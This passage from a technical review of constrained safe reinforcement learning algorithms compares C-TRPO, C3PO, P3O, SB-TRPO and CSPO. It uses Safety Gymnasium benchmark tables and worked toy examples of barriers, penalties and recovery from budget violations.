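| Car Button | 1.0; 36.8; 6,300 | 1.1; 33.5; 6,067 | 0.1; 41.4; 7,334 | 0.2; 40.9; 12,134 |

C-TRPO improved on CPO mainly in locomotion. It cut cost regret by 82% on Ant, 91% on HalfCheetah and 70% on Hopper, with almost the same returns. The Hopper result is uncertain, since its confidence interval runs from about 250 to 2,070. On Humanoid, C-TRPO had higher regret than CPO, but regret was small for both methods.

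In the navigation tasks, C-TRPO reduced regret by 35% on Racecar Circle and was within 4% of CPO on the other three, where it ended over budget. Milosevic and colleagues describe C-TRPO as safe at the end of training, which is true on average across all eight tasks.

They also observe that regret flattens over time in most environments, as violations become rarer or smaller. Car Button looks like an exception. If each update used 20,000 steps, as in a later rerun by *CSPO*, 10 million steps make 500 updates. A regret of 6,300 is then an average excess of 12.6 per update, close to the final excess of 11.8, so the policy was probably over budget for most of training.

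P3O had lower regret than C-TRPO on six of the eight tasks. Milosevic and colleagues attribute this to P3O finishing well under budget, which they say lowers its reward. The navigation results support their view, especially on Racecar Circle, where P3O earned 0.9 and C-TRPO 30.3. In locomotion, however, P3O's returns were higher than C-TRPO's or within about 2% of them. P3O did better by the benchmark's own measures on Ant, Humanoid and Hopper, with almost no regret and no meaningful loss of reward. On HalfCheetah, it earned more but finished over budget.

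PCPO had lower regret than C-TRPO on three tasks and about the same on Ant. Its returns were lower on every task except Point Push, and on HalfCheetah its return was less than half of C-TRPO's.

The results for Lagrangian methods show why final cost alone is not enough to judge safety. TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier ended at a cost of 20.8 on Ant, well within budget, but its regret was 2,774, more than eleven times C-TRPO's. CUP, a projection method, achieved a slightly higher return than C-TRPO on Point Goal but had nearly five times the regret.

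Milosevic and colleagues claim more for the method on the paper's conference page than these results support. They write that "all new behaviors are safe by design" and that the method avoids unsafe actions throughout training. This describes the ideal update from a feasible start, but the algorithm had positive cost regret on all eight tasks.

### Divergence, hysteresis, barrier strength and noise

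Since C-TRPO changes both the trust region and the recovery rule, either could explain its advantage over CPO. Milosevic and colleagues separated the two effects by running each method with and without hysteresis in the recovery rule on all eight tasks. Hysteresis made both methods safer and slightly reduced C-TRPO's return. C-TRPO without hysteresis still had lower cost regret than CPO with it, so the trust-region divergence accounts for part of the advantage.

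The x log x barrier slows and deflects the policy well before it nears the budget, which could explain the improvement even though the barrier is weak at the boundary. This fits the account of Milosevic and colleagues, who credit the improvement to slower and less frequent oscillations around the limit.

On Ant, raising the barrier strength β kept the policy more strictly within the cost budget, with no loss of return up to β = 1. Higher values reduced the return, partly because the estimated barrier term is noisier than the estimated KL divergence. The C-TRPO paper recommends β = 1, but when the barrier uses x log x, this recommendation does not carry over to tasks that measure cost on a different scale.

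The noise test, also on Ant, added random errors of increasing size to the estimated cost values. Cost regret rose with the noise, and the final return fell slightly at a standard deviation of 0.5. The test confirms that poor cost estimates lead to violations. It is weaker evidence of how much noise the method can tolerate in navigation, where the method already exceeded the budget without added noise.

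### Independent reruns

*CSPO* independently tested C-TRPO in 2026 with the same budget, training length and number of seeds. As in the original results, C-TRPO stayed within budget on locomotion but exceeded it on most navigation tasks. Its cost over the last 100 rounds of training was between 15.3 and 23.2 on all five locomotion tasks. In navigation, it was 24.8 on Point Goal, 28.3 on Car Goal, 28.9 on Point Button and 34.8 on Car Button.

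The comparison with CPO was less favourable to C-TRPO this time. On Ant, Humanoid and Hopper, C-TRPO had a lower cost but also a lower return, by 12% on Humanoid. On Car Goal, Point Button and Car Button, it had a higher cost and a lower return. These figures are from the end of training. *CSPO* does not report how often C-TRPO exceeded the budget during training, so its results do not show whether C-TRPO kept its main advantage, lower cost regret.

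*SB-TRPO* tested C-TRPO with a budget of zero on seven tasks. Costs in these tasks are never negative, so no policy can have a positive margin, and C-TRPO's reward update is undefined for every policy. As one would expect from a method that does little but recover, costs were low, but returns were negative on five of the seven tasks. On Hopper, C-TRPO's return was 4.2, compared with 880 for CPO. On a circling task, most of C-TRPO's updates were at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed away from it, which *SB-TRPO* takes as a sign of long periods in recovery.

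## C3PO: a first-order method with a receding penalty

Milosevic and colleagues identify two practical faults in their own C-TRPO. Its second-order update, inherited from TRPO, scales poorly to large networks and uses data inefficiently. The update is also undefined for a policy over budget, so C-TRPO needs a separate recovery mode. They propose central path proximal policy optimisation (C3PO) to address both faults. C3PO adds a single term to PPO's loss, adapted from the penalty in P3O.

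### P3O and exact penalties

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, took an update like CPO's and replaced the budget constraint with a penalty:

maximise 𝔸_r(π′) − κ · max(0, 𝔸_c(π′) − h)

The difference 𝔸_c(π′) − h is the predicted excess over the budget. The penalty is zero within the budget and rises linearly beyond it, with the penalty coefficient κ as its slope. PPO's clipping, applied to both surrogates, replaces the trust region.

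A penalty is exact if some finite coefficient gives the same solution as the constraint. In the toy problem with κ = 2, the objective rises with slope 1 up to p = 0.3 and falls with slope −1 after it, so the maximum is at p = 0.3. A quadratic penalty κ(p − 0.3)² is not exact because its slope at the boundary is zero. For large κ, the optimum under this penalty exceeds the budget by 1/(2κ).

At the constrained optimum, allowing one more unit of cost would increase reward by λ* units, where λ* is the optimal Lagrange multiplier. A penalty with a kink at the boundary can offset this gain for any λ* between 0 and κ, whereas a smooth penalty has only one slope there, which would have to equal λ*.

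### Where the proof needs convexity

Let π* be the best feasible policy. For a policy π that exceeds the budget by e > 0, the proof of exactness is one line:

V_r(π) − κe < V_r(π) − λ*e ≤ V_r(π*)

The first step requires κ > λ*. Zhang and colleagues also allow κ = λ*, and *CSPO* repeats their condition, but equality is not enough. With κ = 1, the toy objective is flat from p = 0.3 to p = 1, so every policy over budget is also optimal. Milosevic and colleagues use the strict inequality in their appendix, although the theorem in their main text allows equality.

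The second step requires π* to maximise the Lagrangian. Zhang and colleagues infer this from the first-order optimality conditions, but the inference relies on convexity, so the proof has the same gap for neural networks as IPO's.

A penalty coefficient can satisfy the theorem's condition and still favour an infeasible policy. Suppose the toy problem also has a wasteful action with reward 0 and cost 1, and the network has a single weight x between 0 and 1. It takes the risky action with probability x², the wasteful one with probability x(1 − x) and the safe one otherwise, so its reward is x² and its cost is x. The best feasible choice is x = 0.3, with a reward of 0.09 and a multiplier of 0.6. A coefficient of κ = 0.8 satisfies the theorem's condition, but x = 1 then has a penalised reward of 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44, which is more than 0.09. The penalty is exact here only if κ exceeds 1.3.

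A finite coefficient can therefore still work without convexity, but the designer can no longer use the multiplier to determine how large the coefficient must be. Choosing an enormous value is not safe either. Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst-case error from using the old policy's visiting frequencies grows in proportion to κ√δ, where δ here is the KL divergence between the old and new policies. They suggest either raising κ during each update, up to a maximum, or rescaling the advantages so that one fixed κ suits many tasks.

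In the reported tests, P3O earned 18% more reward than CPO on a Circle task with an ant robot. Its cost was 46, under the limit of 50, while CPO's was 58. On Point-Gather, P3O earned 47% more reward than CPO, and its cost was 0.51, slightly over the limit of 0.5, while CPO's was 0.73. In a navigation task that tested recovery with two limits, the robot started over its limit for hazards and under its limit for pillars, and ended within both.

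Implementations differ in whether and how they scale the excess cost. Zhang and colleagues multiply it by 1 − γ to put it on the same scale as the surrogate, while OmniSafe's version adds the surrogate directly to the episode's cost minus its limit. In a 1,000-step episode, one extra unit of cost changes the average cost per step by only 0.001, so in OmniSafe the measured cost of the current policy largely decides whether the penalty applies. The penalty therefore tends to stay on or off for a whole update, whatever the new policy does. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025), which trains a walking robot with P3O, avoids the mismatch by dividing the excess and the cost advantages by the same standard deviation.

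### From a barrier to a fraction of the margin

P3O's penalty has no effect while the predicted cost is within the budget, so a policy can move right up to the boundary, as under CPO. C3PO starts the penalty inside the budget, at a point that depends on the current margin.

The derivation starts from C-TRPO with the −log x barrier. Milosevic and colleagues first split its single radius in two, with a limit δ_KL on the KL divergence and a limit δ_B on the barrier term. Let u = 𝔸_c(π′)/h be the fraction of the margin that an update would use. The barrier term depends on nothing else:

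−log(1 − u) − u ≤ δ_B

For rising costs the left side increases with u, so the inequality is equivalent to u ≤ w for a single number w. To find it, set v = 1 − w and rearrange the equality to

(−v) · e^(−v) = −e^(−1−δ_B)

The Lambert W function is the inverse of x · eˣ. Its principal branch gives

w = 1 + W(−e^(−1−δ_B))

A barrier radius of 0.02 gives w ≈ 0.19. The experiments used w = 0.05, which corresponds to a radius of 0.0013. To match that radius with δ = 0.01, C-TRPO would need a barrier strength β of about 7.7.

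The barrier has thus become the constraint 𝔸_c(π′) ≤ wh, which is CPO's constraint with the margin reduced to a twentieth of its size.

The equivalence holds only while cost is rising. C-TRPO's barrier term also limits how far cost can fall, and at this radius an update could enlarge the margin by only about 5%. C3PO has no such limit, so it can move away from the boundary faster.

C3PO enforces the constraint with P3O's kind of penalty. The loss to minimise is

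PPO loss + κ · max(0, 𝔸_c(π′) − min(h, wh))

The surrogate 𝔸_c is clipped as in PPO. For each sampled action, the code takes the larger of the clipped and unclipped values, so clipping can only raise the predicted cost.

With w = 1 the loss is exactly P3O's. With a smaller w and a positive margin, the penalty begins at a cost of V_c + wh, which is 0.205 for the toy policy at p = 0.2. Once the policy reaches that cost, the point where the penalty begins recedes to just under 0.21. P2BPO's penalty instead stays at the budget and biases the optimum.

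The exactness theorem covers one idealised update. With the visiting frequencies fixed, both surrogates are linear in the action probabilities, so the update is a convex problem for a policy stored as a table, but not in a network's weights. Milosevic and Scherf (2025) acknowledge in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* that, for this reason, deep reinforcement learning always seeks a local optimum. C3PO also replaces the KL limit with clipping, and no theorem shows that its policies stay near the central path.

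### How quickly the margin runs out

An update that uses its full allowance leaves 95% of the margin, so 0.95ⁿ of it remains after n such updates, or 9.9% after 45 and 1% after 90. Starting from p = 0.1, the toy policy reaches 0.11 after one such update, 0.28 after 45 and 0.298 after 90, whereas CPO reached 0.27 in three updates. In a run of 500 updates, a delay of 45 updates is modest. It also gives the policy time to make improvements that don't raise the cost, which the penalty doesn't affect.

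When w is small, noise in the cost estimates also pushes the policy inwards on balance. If the estimated cost is too low, the policy may use only a twentieth of the apparent margin. If the estimate is so high that the margin looks negative, the loss pushes the policy to remove the entire apparent excess. If every toy update reaches its target exactly and uses 1,000 sampled actions, the average upward and downward steps balance about 1.2 standard errors inside the budget, near p = 0.28. C3PO has no barrier bias in theory, but noisy costs produce a similar bias, which shrinks as the sample grows.

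### Starting over budget

For a negative margin, h is smaller than wh, so min(h, wh) is h and the loss becomes P3O's. Recovery needs no separate mode. While the predicted cost stays over budget, the update follows the combined advantage

A_r − κA_c

and reward and cost compete directly. The cost falls under a small natural-gradient step only if κ exceeds r/s, the ratio from CPO's update that measures how much reward a unit of cost buys locally. In the toy problem that ratio is 1. With κ = 30 and clipping at 0.8 and 1.2, fully optimised updates take the policy from p = 0.6 to 0.48, 0.38 and 0.30.

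Recovery can require a larger coefficient than exactness does. In the one-weight example, κ = 1.5 is enough to make x = 0.3 the best choice, but a policy that starts at x = 0.8 gains 1.6 units of reward per unit of cost, which exceeds κ, so it climbs to x = 1. Only a coefficient of at least 2 brings the policy back from every starting point.

Keeping reward in the update lets C3PO favour the higher-reward action among equally safe ways of reducing cost. If the toy problem included the earlier third action, with reward 0.5 and cost 0, C3PO would favour it over the safe action, whereas C-TRPO's recovery step would not. At κ = 30 the effect is slight, because the reward difference of 0.5 is small relative to the penalty of 30 on the risky action. A smaller κ would give the difference more influence, but the policy might then fail to recover.

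The loss also does not require a recovering policy to end up below the budget. With exact estimates, C3PO would bring the toy policy to p = 0.3 and hold it there, with no margin and hence no allowance. The policy would then follow the boundary rather than an interior path. C-TRPO avoids this by using a stricter recovery level.

### The benchmark

Milosevic and colleagues tested C3PO on the eight Safety Gymnasium tasks used for C-TRPO, with the same budget of 25 and the same training set-up. They set w to 0.05 and κ to 30, with a linear schedule for κ. The table gives final return and cost for C3PO, C-TRPO and two versions of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, the second using the PID rule.

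| Task | C3PO | C-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3043; 15.0 | 3019; 13.2 | 3210; 28.9 | 3205; 26.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 2458; 13.3 | 2841; 12.1 | 3033; 23.2 | 3036; 26.5 |
| Humanoid | 5389; 1.2 | 5746; 12.2 | 5814; 12.7 | 5877; 20.3 |
| Hopper | 1674; 9.9 | 1621; 17.7 | 240; 38.8 | 1657; 18.6 |
| Racecar Circle | 25.9; 5.0 | 29.5; 20.2 | 30.9; 31.7 | 8.1; 33.3 |
| Point Goal | 23.8; 37.9 | 19.3; 23.3 | 9.4; 22.5 | 6.1; 21.8 |
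| Point Push | 4.5; 20.2 | 1.0; 25.3 | 0.6; 18.2 | 1.0; 22.8 |
| Car Button | 2.3; 53.4 | 1.1; 34.0 | 0.3; 39.2 | −1.2; 23.8 |

C-TRPO's costs in the C3PO paper are lower than in the original C-TRPO paper on every task except Humanoid, where they are equal. The barrier may be one reason, since the C3PO paper describes C-TRPO with −log x and the original experiments used x log x.

Milosevic and colleagues conclude that C3PO satisfies constraints more tightly than earlier penalty and Lagrangian methods, but their results only partly support this. The next table lists, for each method, the number of tasks it finished within budget, its total final excess over budget on the other tasks, and the number of tasks where it had the highest return among the methods within budget.

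| Method | Tasks within budget | Total excess | Best return within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3PO | 6 | 41.3 | 2 |
| C-TRPO | 6 | 9.3 | 1 |
| P3O | 6 | 17.9 | 1 |
| PPO-PID | 5 | 11.0 | 2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 38.6 | 1 |
| CPO | 3 | 16.4 | 1 |
| P2BPO | 3 | 141.7 | 0 |

C3PO was within budget as often as any method, but its violations were large. Only P2BPO had a larger total excess, most of it from a cost of 125 on Car Button. Milosevic and colleagues suspect that this is because P2BPO lacks a penalty coefficient.

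The paper's headline comparison hides C3PO's failures on Car Button and Point Goal. It uses the interquartile mean, which pools the runs from all tasks and drops the highest and lowest quarters. With eight tasks and five seeds, this drops the ten runs with the highest cost, and most of those are probably among C3PO's ten runs on the two failed tasks. The interquartile mean is sensible for limiting the effect of outlying returns, but a cost budget has to be met on each task.

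The failures are probably not due to w. When the policy is over budget, C3PO and P3O have the same form of loss, yet P3O finished Point Goal at a cost of 17.1 and C3PO at 37.9. The coefficient, its schedule and the way each implementation scales its terms are more likely causes. On Point Goal, C3PO kept 89% of unconstrained PPO's return but reduced its cost by only a quarter, so the penalty did not outweigh the reward.

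On the locomotion tasks, C3PO erred in the opposite direction, ending between 10 and 24 below the budget on all four. Its return was 13% lower than C-TRPO's on HalfCheetah and 6% lower on Humanoid. Forty-five full steps would have used most of the unused budget. The inward push from noisy estimates could explain why the policies stopped short, as could the clipped surrogate, which overstates costs.

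### Does an interior path improve the final reward?

Milosevic and colleagues dispute the assumption, made in most work on safe exploration, that staying within budget during training reduces final reward. They argue that reaching the curved boundary early can trap a neural policy in a poor local optimum, while a policy that approaches slowly from inside can first improve in directions that use none of the budget.

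The paper's direct evidence is a set of learning curves in which Lagrangian methods oscillate around the budget while C3PO stays below it and ends with more reward. The paper describes the additional examples in its appendix as "hand-picked", so the curves show that the effect can occur but not how often.

The full results are mixed. The best support comes from Point Push, where C3PO's return was 4.5, compared with 0.9 for unconstrained PPO and at most 1.1 for any other method. A constraint can't raise the best achievable return, so C3PO must have found a better solution than the other methods did, but the uncertainty is large (±2.6 over five seeds). Hopper also fits the argument, since PPO-Lagrangian's return collapsed to 240, although PPO-PID came within about 1% of C3PO. On HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian finished within budget with 23% more return than C3PO, and on Humanoid PPO-PID did so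 with 9% more.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the path. P3O is C3PO with w = 1, so running both with the same κ and code would show the effect of the smaller allowance. In the benchmark, P3O instead used the settings that Zhang and colleagues recommend.

In theory, the argument also fails for some boundaries. Suppose a policy has two weights x and y between 0 and 1, a reward of x + 1.2y and a cost of xy, with a budget of 0.3. From (0.2, 0.1), plain gradient ascent meets the boundary at about (0.56, 0.53), then slides along it to (0.3, 1) for a reward of 1.5. A method that lets the cost rise only very slowly begins by improving the reward at nearly constant cost, reaching (1, 0.02). From there it can only raise y to 0.3, so it ends at a worse optimum, with a reward of 1.36.

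Milosevic and colleagues presented C3PO at an ICML 2025 workshop on exploration, and their later work has not settled the question. Milosevic and Scherf extended the underlying geometry to nonlinear objectives, such as the diversity of a set of policies, but tested it only on small problems. In 2026, Milosevic and colleagues returned to eight Safety Gymnasium tasks in their work on stochastic decision horizons, which treats violations as shortening the time over which a policy earns reward. They compared their new methods with CPO and C-TRPO, but not with C3PO.

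## Recovery without a separate phase: SB-TRPO and CSPO

C3PO keeps reward in the update while a policy is over budget, but a preset coefficient sets the balance between reward and cost. SB-TRPO and CSPO, which don't use barriers, also have no separate recovery phase, but they compute that balance from the gradients at each update. *SB-TRPO* argues that CPO and C-TRPO devote too much of training to reducing cost alone, and *CSPO* argues that log barriers need a feasible start and lead to suboptimal policies. Both papers also test barrier methods, so their results are a useful outside check on those methods.

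### A budget of zero

When the budget is zero and costs are never negative, no policy has a positive margin, so a log barrier is undefined for every policy. The algorithm of Milosevic and colleagues requires a recovery level b_H with 0 < b_H ≤ b, which is impossible when the budget b is zero. The Slater condition also fails, because no policy has a cost strictly below the budget. Theorems that assume this condition, including CSPO's, therefore do not apply.

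In the toy problem, no KL trust region reaches p = 0, so exact CPO would stay in recovery forever. Linearised CPO leaves recovery at about p = 0.02 (with δ = 0.01), where it wrongly predicts that one update can reach zero cost.

With a zero budget, multiplier methods still run, but the multiplier can only rise because no policy is ever under budget. *SB-TRPO* points out that the result depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value. A zero budget is easier for fixed penalties. In the toy problem, any fixed multiplier above 1 makes p = 0 the unique optimum, whereas no fixed multiplier singled out the best policy when the budget was 0.3. P3O's penalty is always active at a zero budget, so it becomes a fixed multiplier of this kind.

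A very small positive budget restores the interior but leaves little margin for estimation error. With a budget of 0.01 and a policy at p = 0.005, an estimate of p from 1,000 sampled actions has a standard error of 0.0022, nearly half the margin between p and the budget.

### Expected cost and safety on every trajectory

A positive budget for expected cost doesn't determine how that cost is spread across episodes. An average of 25 per episode could mean that every episode costs 25, or that one in forty costs 1,000 and the rest cost nothing. If any cost means a collision with a person, neither is acceptable. *SB-TRPO* therefore starts from a stricter requirement, that the probability of ever incurring a cost is zero. When costs are never negative, this is equivalent to an expected cost of zero, because non-negative numbers average zero only if all of them are zero (apart from events of probability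 zero), so the stricter problem is an ordinary CMDP with b = 0.

The equivalence fails if costs can be negative, as in Safe RLHF, where very safe responses offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls this "safety compensation". Counting only the positive part of each response's cost would remove the offsets.

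*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) limits the tail of the cost distribution, a requirement between a limit on average cost and a ban on any cost. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a high cost from the mean and variance. The method extends CPO's switched recovery to three levels. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit on mean cost, the update minimises the mean cost. If some policies meet that limit but none of them meets the tail condition, the update minimises the tail measure among them. Otherwise, it maximises reward under both constraints. None of the three updates guarantees that the resulting policy satisfies the tail limit.

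### How SB-TRPO mixes reward and cost

SB-TRPO does not ask each update to reach the budget. It asks for a fixed share of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. Let c* be the lowest cost of any policy in the trust region, and let ρ, the safety bias, be a number between 0 and 1. (The paper writes β, which here stands for barrier strength.) The ideal update is

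maximise V_r(π′) subject to V_c(π′) ≤ V_c(π) − ρ(V_c(π) − c*) and average KL(π, π′) ≤ δ

This problem always has a solution, because the policy with cost c* meets both constraints.

The practical version combines two steps that have already appeared, the TRPO step for reward and CPO's recovery step for cost:

x_r = √(2δ/q) G⁻¹g_r and x_c = −√(2δ/s) G⁻¹g_c
x = (1 − τ) x_r + τ x_c

Both steps end on the surface of the same ellipsoid, so any mixture of them stays inside it. What remains is to choose τ. The recovery step lowers the predicted cost by √(2δs), the most that one update can achieve. The reward step changes it by C√(2δs), where C = r/√(qs) measures the conflict between reward and cost. C is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if raising reward also lowers cost. The mixture has to lower the cost by ρ√(2δs), and the smallest τ that does so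 is

τ = (ρ + C) / (1 + C)

or zero if C is below −ρ, when the reward step alone lowers the cost enough. Substituting τ back gives the predicted change in reward:

√(2δq) · (1 − ρ − C)

The first factor is the most reward that one update can gain. With ρ = 0.75, the value used in the main experiments, an update gains a quarter of that maximum if reward and cost are unrelated. If C is above 0.25, reward falls. In the toy problem C is always 1, so each update lowers reward by three quarters of the maximum. Even without a separate recovery phase, then, reward rises during recovery only if the conflict is mild.

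Mixing two finished steps also leaves part of the trust region unused, because the mixture lies inside the ellipsoid and not on its surface. For C = 0, the exact solution of the linearised problem would gain 66% of the maximum reward, compared with 25% for the mixture, with the same reduction in cost. *SB-TRPO* derives the exact solution but does not use it, on the grounds that it is numerically fragile for large networks.

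*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a similar mixture in the recovery step of its algorithm ACPO, with a weight t on the cost direction. The cost falls only if t exceeds C/(1 + C), which is one half in the worst case. SB-TRPO instead computes its weight from C at each update. (ACPO's printed formula subtracts the reward direction, although the stated aim is to lose as little reward as possible.)

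Setting ρ = 1 in the ideal update gives CPO with a zero budget. The update must then reach c*. If c* is zero, this requirement is CPO's ordinary constraint. Otherwise, it gives CPO's recovery step, with ties broken in favour of reward. The practical version differs slightly because ρ = 1 gives τ = 1, so it takes the pure cost step even when CPO's linear model would allow a step that improves reward.

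### Why a slower cost reduction can earn more

*SB-TRPO* gives an example in which reducing cost as fast as possible permanently lowers reward. In a version without discounting, an agent enters a room with probability p₁. Inside, it takes either a risky action, with probability p₂, or a safe one. The risky action has a cost of 1, and the safe action has a reward of 1. Staying outside has no reward or cost. The best policy always enters and never takes the risky action.

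The cost is p₁p₂, so a recovery step lowers both probabilities. Starting from p₁ = p₂ = 0.5, small recovery steps bring the cost to zero with p₁ at one third, and the agent then earns a third of the possible reward. Under exact CPO updates, p₁ can never rise again because, as long as p₂ is positive, entering more often adds cost and uses up part of the trust region. With ρ = 0.75, SB-TRPO's mixture lowers p₁ only slightly at first. Once p₂ is below about 0.3, p₁ rises towards 1.

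With exact updates on finite problems, the cost converges to the lowest possible value from any starting policy. If ρ is below 1, the reward also converges to the best achievable at that cost. The proof uses the linearity of occupancy measures. Mixing a share ρ of a better policy's occupancy measure into the current policy's achieves the required cost reduction, so if the reward stopped short of the best value, some permitted update would improve it. C-TRPO's convergence theorem, by contrast, needs a strictly feasible start.

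The practical version has a weaker guarantee. With exact gradients and a small enough step, the cost falls whenever its gradient is non-zero, and the reward does not fall if C is zero or negative.

### Tests with a zero budget

*SB-TRPO* compared the method with ten others on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, using the hardest versions of the navigation tasks. Each run lasted 20 million steps, with five seeds per method, and every baseline had a budget of zero. Each cell gives the return, the cost and the share of episodes with zero cost.

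| Task | SB-TRPO | C-TRPO | CPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5; 0.3; 99% | 0.6; 3.9; 97% | 1.0; 1.0; 99% | 7.6; 11; 94% |
| Point Push | 0.4; 8.0; 79% | −1.7; 7.8; 83% | −1.6; 5.8; 77% | 0.3; 15; 78% |
| Car Push | 0.5; 14; 71% | −1.3; 8.9; 88% | −1.4; 4.2; 93% | 0.4; 28; 76% |
| Point Goal | 2.4; 18; 68% | −2.5; 8.7; 88% | −1.5; 9.3; 86% | 0.05; 36; 64% |
| Car Goal | 2.1; 18; 66% | −2.1; 8.5; 89% | −0.9; 13; 82% | 0.7; 40; 52% |
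| Hopper | 860; 0.0; 100% | 4.2; 0.0; 100% | 880; 0.0; 100% | 110; 0.0; 98% |
| Swimmer | 49; 0.9; 98% | −18; 0.1; 97% | −3.8; 0.0; 99% | 110; 0.2; 88% |

Only SB-TRPO and P3O had a positive return on every task. That fits the analysis above, since P3O's fixed penalty needs no interior. SB-TRPO had a larger share of cost-free episodes than P3O on six of the seven tasks, though by only one percentage point on Point Push. On the seventh, Car Push, P3O had 76% and SB-TRPO had 71%.

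SB-TRPO's cost still stayed well above zero in most of the navigation tasks. On Point Goal, about a third of its episodes were unsafe and its average cost was 18, not far below the budget of 25 that other studies allow. C-TRPO and CPO were much safer there, but their returns were negative. *SB-TRPO* attributes the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, which affect every method, and recommends extra safeguards at deployment.

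A method with a lower average cost can still be unsafe in more episodes. On Swimmer, P3O had a lower average cost than SB-TRPO (0.2 against 0.9) but incurred some cost in 12% of its episodes, compared with 2% for SB-TRPO.

These runs test switched recovery rather than C-TRPO's barrier, because the feasible set had no interior for the barrier to act in. CPO and C-TRPO share a recovery step, so their returns on Hopper probably differ so much because CPO can resume maximising reward when the margin is exactly zero, whereas C-TRPO's divergence needs a positive margin. On Car Circle, most of SB-TRPO's updates were at 60 to 70 degrees to the reward gradient and so pointed towards more reward, whereas most of CPO's and C-TRPO's did not.

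SB-TRPO estimates advantages without the learned value networks that the other methods use. This difference could have explained part of its lead, but C-TRPO also had negative returns without those networks on all three tasks where *SB-TRPO* tested it. Raising the baselines' budget from 0 to 15 helped little. On the easier tasks, they became less safe with little increase in returns. On the harder tasks, their returns rose modestly, but they became clearly less safe.

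*SB-TRPO* ran C3PO with w = 0.05 and κ = 50. In videos of the trained policies, C3PO and P3O moved forward most reliably on Swimmer and made the fewest unsafe movements. On Car Goal, C3PO, CPO and C-TRPO all avoided the area containing the goals.

SB-TRPO has a weakness that a barrier would address. On Car Circle, policies that had reached almost zero cost sometimes became unsafe again for a while, because the update doesn't measure how far a safe policy is from the boundary. Once the cost gradient is zero, the update is an ordinary TRPO step on reward.

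### CSPO: the shortest step back to the budget

CSPO is for positive budgets and builds on PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. Its starting point is the smallest parameter change that would bring an infeasible policy back to the budget. Let e = V_c − b be the violation, which is the margin with its sign reversed. Under the linear model the problem is

minimise ½‖x‖² subject to e + g_c · x = 0

The shortest route to a plane is perpendicular to it, so x must be a multiple of g_c. The constraint fixes the multiple:

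x = −(e / ‖g_c‖²) g_c, with length e / ‖g_c‖

The step length is the violation divided by the norm of the cost gradient, so the same violation needs a shorter step where the cost is steeper in the parameters. CPO finds the nearest point on the budget plane in the same way, but measures length with the Fisher matrix G.

In the toy problem, with the log-odds of the risky action as the parameter, a policy at p = 0.6 has a violation of 0.3 and a gradient of 0.24. A step of 1.25 takes it to p = 0.30. At p = 0.99 the gradient is only 0.0099, and the step would be 70, which would almost eliminate the risky action. The formula is unreliable in very flat regions, and CSPO limits and smooths the weight it derives from the gradient.

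A full step to the boundary is also risky when the estimates are noisy, so CSPO aims to remove only a fraction f of the violation. It doesn't take this step directly. It adds to the loss a penalty whose gradient at the current policy equals the desired correction:

(f/2) · w · max(0, e(θ))², with w = 1 / ‖g_c‖²

CSPO computes w once per update and then holds it constant. The multiplier term λe(θ) stays in the loss, so for an infeasible policy the total weight on the cost gradient is

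λ_eff = λ + f w e

This effective multiplier responds immediately to a violation, while λ changes slowly. At p = 0.6 with f = 0.85 and λ = 0, the multiplier is 4.4, which outweighs the toy reward's slope of 1. But the correction weakens as the violation shrinks. With λ held at zero, the policy would settle at p = 0.36 for f = 0.85 and at p = 0.51 for f = 0.3, so λ has to remove the remaining violation. *CSPO* proves more generally that a small update is guaranteed to reduce the violation only if the violation exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/f.

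Changing the units of cost leaves the correction unchanged, because e and g_c scale together, but changing how the policy is parametrised alters it. If the toy policy's parameter is p itself, the gradient is 1 and the effective multiplier at p = 0.6 is only 0.26, so p keeps rising until λ has grown. *CSPO* suggests using the Fisher matrix in future work, which would remove this dependence on parametrisation.

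### Why the solutions stay the same

A candidate solution of a constrained problem must satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions: the policy is feasible, the gradient of the Lagrangian is zero for some λ ≥ 0, and λ is zero if the margin is positive. CSPO's penalty and its slope are both zero at any feasible policy, including one exactly on the boundary, so adding the penalty doesn't change the conditions or the KKT points.

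CSPO thus has no barrier bias. The proof would hold for any smooth penalty that vanishes inside the budget, so it does not favour this particular scaling. Because the penalty vanishes there, nothing slows a feasible policy as it approaches the boundary except any value λ retains from earlier violations.

### CSPO and the barrier methods side by side

The table gives final return and cost from *CSPO*'s tests on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost budget of 25 and five seeds. The figures are interquartile means over the last 100 of 500 training epochs.

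| Task | CSPO | C-TRPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3232; 24.5 | 3043; 18.0 | 3124; 26.6 |
| Humanoid | 6497; 18.0 | 5451; 15.9 | 6270; 30.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 2008; 15.5 | 2749; 15.3 | 1826; 23.8 |
| Hopper | 1692; 7.1 | 1597; 23.2 | 186; 27.1 |
| Swimmer | 91; 4.8 | 68; 16.5 | 45; 25.6 |
| Car Button | 0.7; 23.4 | 0.7; 34.8 | 1.1; 34.7 |
| Car Goal | 27.1; 24.0 | 23.1; 28.3 | 27.4; 27.1 |
| Point Button | 10.2; 24.4 | 6.5; 28.9 | 7.9; 28.6 |
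| Point Goal | 23.8; 23.7 | 19.3; 24.8 | 23.4; 27.5 |

CSPO finished within budget on all nine tasks, C-TRPO on six and IPO on one. IPO's excess was usually small, but an interior-point method is supposed to finish within budget. On Hopper, P3O also finished within budget, at 24.4, with a return of 1,255.

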